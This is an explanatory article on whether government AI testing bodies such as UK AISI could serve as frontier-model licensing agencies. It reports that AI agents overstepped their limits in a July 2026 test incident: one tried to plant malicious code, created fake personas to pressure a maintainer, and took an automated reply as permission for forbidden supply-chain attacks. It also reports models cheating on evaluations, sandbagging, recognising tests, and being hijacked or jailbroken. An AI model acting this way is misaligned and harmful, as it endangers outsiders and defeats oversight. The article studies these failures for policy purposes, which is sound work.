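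Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year, almost nine times what CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, receives. Both budgets are far smaller than those of the older licensing agencies.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Power over a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 100 | About £66 million ($88 million) | None |
| US CAISI | Fewer than AISI | About $10 million | None of its own |
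| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, for all its duties | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can restrict or withdraw them |
| FDA | About 18,000 in 2023, before layoffs | About $7 billion | Can refuse approval |
| NRC | Just under 3,000 posts in 2025 | Nearly $1 billion | Can refuse a licence |

The difference in size between AISI and the FDA is less alarming than it looks, because the FDA also oversees food, medical devices and thousands of factories, while only a handful of companies make frontier models. Merlin Stein, who studied the FDA as a model for AI oversight, said in 2023 that there was no need to match its staff of 18,000. CAISI's $10 million in funding is harder to defend, because most of the leading developers are American.

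A small team can still find security flaws that a developer has missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an attacker could have controlled the computer remotely and impersonated the user on other websites.

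CAISI had early access to that product under a voluntary agreement. AISI relies on similar agreements, and in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Testing requires much less computing power than training. A dozen runs of AISI's hardest hacking test cost about $2,000 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but building the test took five months. An agency therefore needs skilled people more than it needs a large data centre. It also needs secure premises, because its staff will handle unreleased models with the safeguards turned off.

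### Attacks on a simulated company

AISI's hacking tests began with short puzzles in which a model has to find hidden data. No model could solve the expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given AISI solved 73% of them. But a real attacker has to complete many steps across a network, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

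Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

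AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, supplied by Anthropic, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, luck alone could easily explain the rise. The results on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site, are better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version never completed it and the newer one did so three times. The public could not have learned much about the newer version from a licence for the earlier one, although both had the same name.

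AISI's next test, a network called Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and took advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weaknesses, so a model had to find its own way in. The goal was to take control of the part of the network that held research. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

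| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

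AISI published the Zero Energy results at the start of December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 to succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reasons for caution, including that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

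Despite the mistake in the set-up, this is good evidence that government staff can measure a dangerous ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors succeeded every time, a difference that luck cannot plausibly explain. A licensing agency would want to know whether a new model has such an ability, and AISI found this out for a few thousand dollars in running costs.

### When the test reached real people

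In July 2026 one of AISI's tests put outsiders at risk. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour, but some of the AI agents had been acting on the live internet since 25 July.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions that agents took outside a simulation, in ten of 122 runs. Staff had been using seven models to compare two simulated networks. They had given the agents internet access for downloading tools and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unauthorized actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

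In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created fake people online to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

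According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. But AISI had not told the agents to use the internet only for downloads, or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. Nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked, and AISI admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

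The incident shows a risk of licensing itself, because testers have to remove protections that the public version of a model has to learn what it can do, and a licensing agency would do this with every new model. It doesn't show that officials are unusually careless, since developers made similar mistakes that summer. AISI has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Turning the internet off protects outsiders but makes a test less realistic, because real attackers can go online.

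AISI also based a new test on the incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the institute placed the model in a simulation where it could attack open-source software outside its assigned task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task more clearly, the model still occasionally carried out a full attack.

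A developer might never have thought to test for this without the July incident. AISI accepts that it still has no good way to find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

AISI's tests go out of date within months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview could solve all six of the longest puzzles in AISI's standard set every time, even under a tight token limit, so staff could no longer tell how long a task the model could handle. The Zero Energy test was supposed to stay useful for longer, but the first models to solve it did so in every run they finished.

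This matters less for licensing than for research. A licensing agency needs to know whether a model exceeds a legal limit, but often not by how much. If the law restricted any model that could take over a well-defended network unaided, Zero Energy would have been enough to restrict both Astra models. The agency would need a harder test only if legislators raised the limit. In October, Britain announced an extra £120 million for AISI to pay for more tests, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

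Showing that a model is below the limit is much harder. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a success proves that a model has at least that much ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability. AISI found that models kept improving as it raised their token budget, up to the highest it tried. An attacker with more money or better tools might therefore succeed at tasks that AISI's agents failed.

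Models can also notice that they are being tested. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results, and it could have affected them in either direction. A model might attack more freely because it has worked out that the people in the test aren't real, or behave better because it expects someone to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that seeing no failures in tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

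A model might even hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 AISI tried ten ways of detecting this in models that its staff had set up to underperform. Training a model on a single correct answer usually restored its full ability, though it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging. This method requires permission to retrain the model, which outside testers seldom get. In July 2026 AISI also reported that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations. Testers therefore have to review what a model did as well as its score, which takes experienced staff.

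None of these methods can guarantee that a model will behave safely after release, so an agency would still need to limit the initial release and require the developer to report serious incidents.

### From goodwill to legal powers

A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can refuse to share its next model. So far the leading companies have kept cooperating, partly because AISI finds problems they can fix. But a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result, and AISI's staff may feel pressure from the risk of losing access when they write a critical report.

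Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can also test a model itself, fine a company that obstructs it and order a model off the European market. These powers give the EU more independence than AISI has, although it still has to hire people who can use them. Britain could pass a similar law, but developers would have less reason to obey it because the British market is much smaller.

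Legal power can also help an agency become competent. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The AI Now Institute uses her argument to describe the FDA as producing knowledge as well as judging products. Connor Dunlop, Stein's co-author, writes that Britain's AISI receives early access to models but has to find the dangers itself, whereas a drug company has to prove its case to the FDA. If AI developers had to do the same, they would pay for much of the research that AISI does now.

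This is a good reason to give an agency powers before it is fully expert. But the FDA had decades to learn, and the kinds of harm it looked for did not change every few months. AI Now also doubts that anyone can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. An AI agency would probably learn fastest if its first law covered a few dangers it can already measure, such as hacking, and let it add others as tests improved.

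Fees on AI developers could fund the evaluations. If developers paid as much per model as drug companies paid per application in 2025, 20 models a year would bring in $86 million, about as much as AISI's annual budget. Drug companies bargain with the FDA over its fees. Legislators could avoid this with AI developers by setting the fee in law and excluding the industry from negotiations about how to spend the money.

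### Could private auditors do it instead?

Illinois and California have turned to private experts, Illinois through a measure called SB 315 and California through a register of AI auditors. Auditing firms can pay market salaries and hire quickly, and a state government could hardly build its own AISI. A public register may help officials see who is doing this work and exclude a dishonest firm, but being listed would not show that an auditor could design anything like Zero Energy.

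MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, thinks outside testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. His American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release, although a company could release its model if the agency missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

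Gottheimer is partly right about secrecy, because judging whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge. AISI has also said that state evaluators add national security expertise. He is less convincing about capacity, since AISI needed SpecterOps to build its hardest test. After the July incident, AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. Governments already give security clearances to defence contractors and could give them to a few auditors.

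The more serious weakness of private audits is that an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants the next contract. The Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA had a similar conflict of interest, because their careers depended on Boeing. The agency could instead choose the auditor, pay it from the developers' fees and repeat some of its tests. Auditors would then add to the agency's capacity, and the agency's own staff would need only enough expertise to spot a bad audit.

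Government testers can have conflicts of interest too. The department that houses AISI also promotes the British AI industry. The October budget that increased AISI's funding also gave £140 million to a unit that backs British AI companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Atomic Energy Commission had a much more serious conflict of this kind because it also issued the licences. If Britain ever gave AISI the power to license, it would have good reason to move the institute out of the department first.

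### Measuring a risk and accepting it

In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts had once needed minutes to find a method that worked for almost any harmful request, but a few generations of models later they needed several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In 2026 Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

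Other testers can check the six-hour measurement. Whether six hours is long enough is also partly a factual question, because it depends on how many criminals have the skill and patience to do the same. But people who agreed on that number could still disagree about how many successful attacks to tolerate in return for a useful product. A law requiring unbreakable safeguards would have kept every model AISI had tested off the market.

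The same ability can also help some people and harm others. In October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A bank with a large security team can use such a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, but a small clinic may have nobody to install a fix before it is attacked. An official who approves the model accepts that risk on the clinic's behalf, and a test of the model's hacking ability cannot show whether doing so is fair.

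No government has yet decided what counts as safe enough for a frontier model. In 2024 *Certified Safe* urged policymakers to start specifying the conditions a model must meet before release. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models still leaves each company to propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. Without such a standard, officials applying a licensing law would have to invent one as they handled the first applications.

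Legislators could set the limits themselves for the few dangers that testers can measure, and revise them regularly. They could also separate the people who test a model from the person who decides whether to license it. The testers would publish what they found and how uncertain they were, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The decision-maker would have to explain in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable. These rules would make it harder for a minister to present a political choice as a scientific result, or to press the testers for a more convenient number.

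Britain already has an agency that evaluates frontier AI models, which is the first half of a licensing system. The government created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to inform policy and provide technical tools for regulation, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. But when AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in more than a quarter of its simulated runs, no British official had to decide whether the public should accept that risk.
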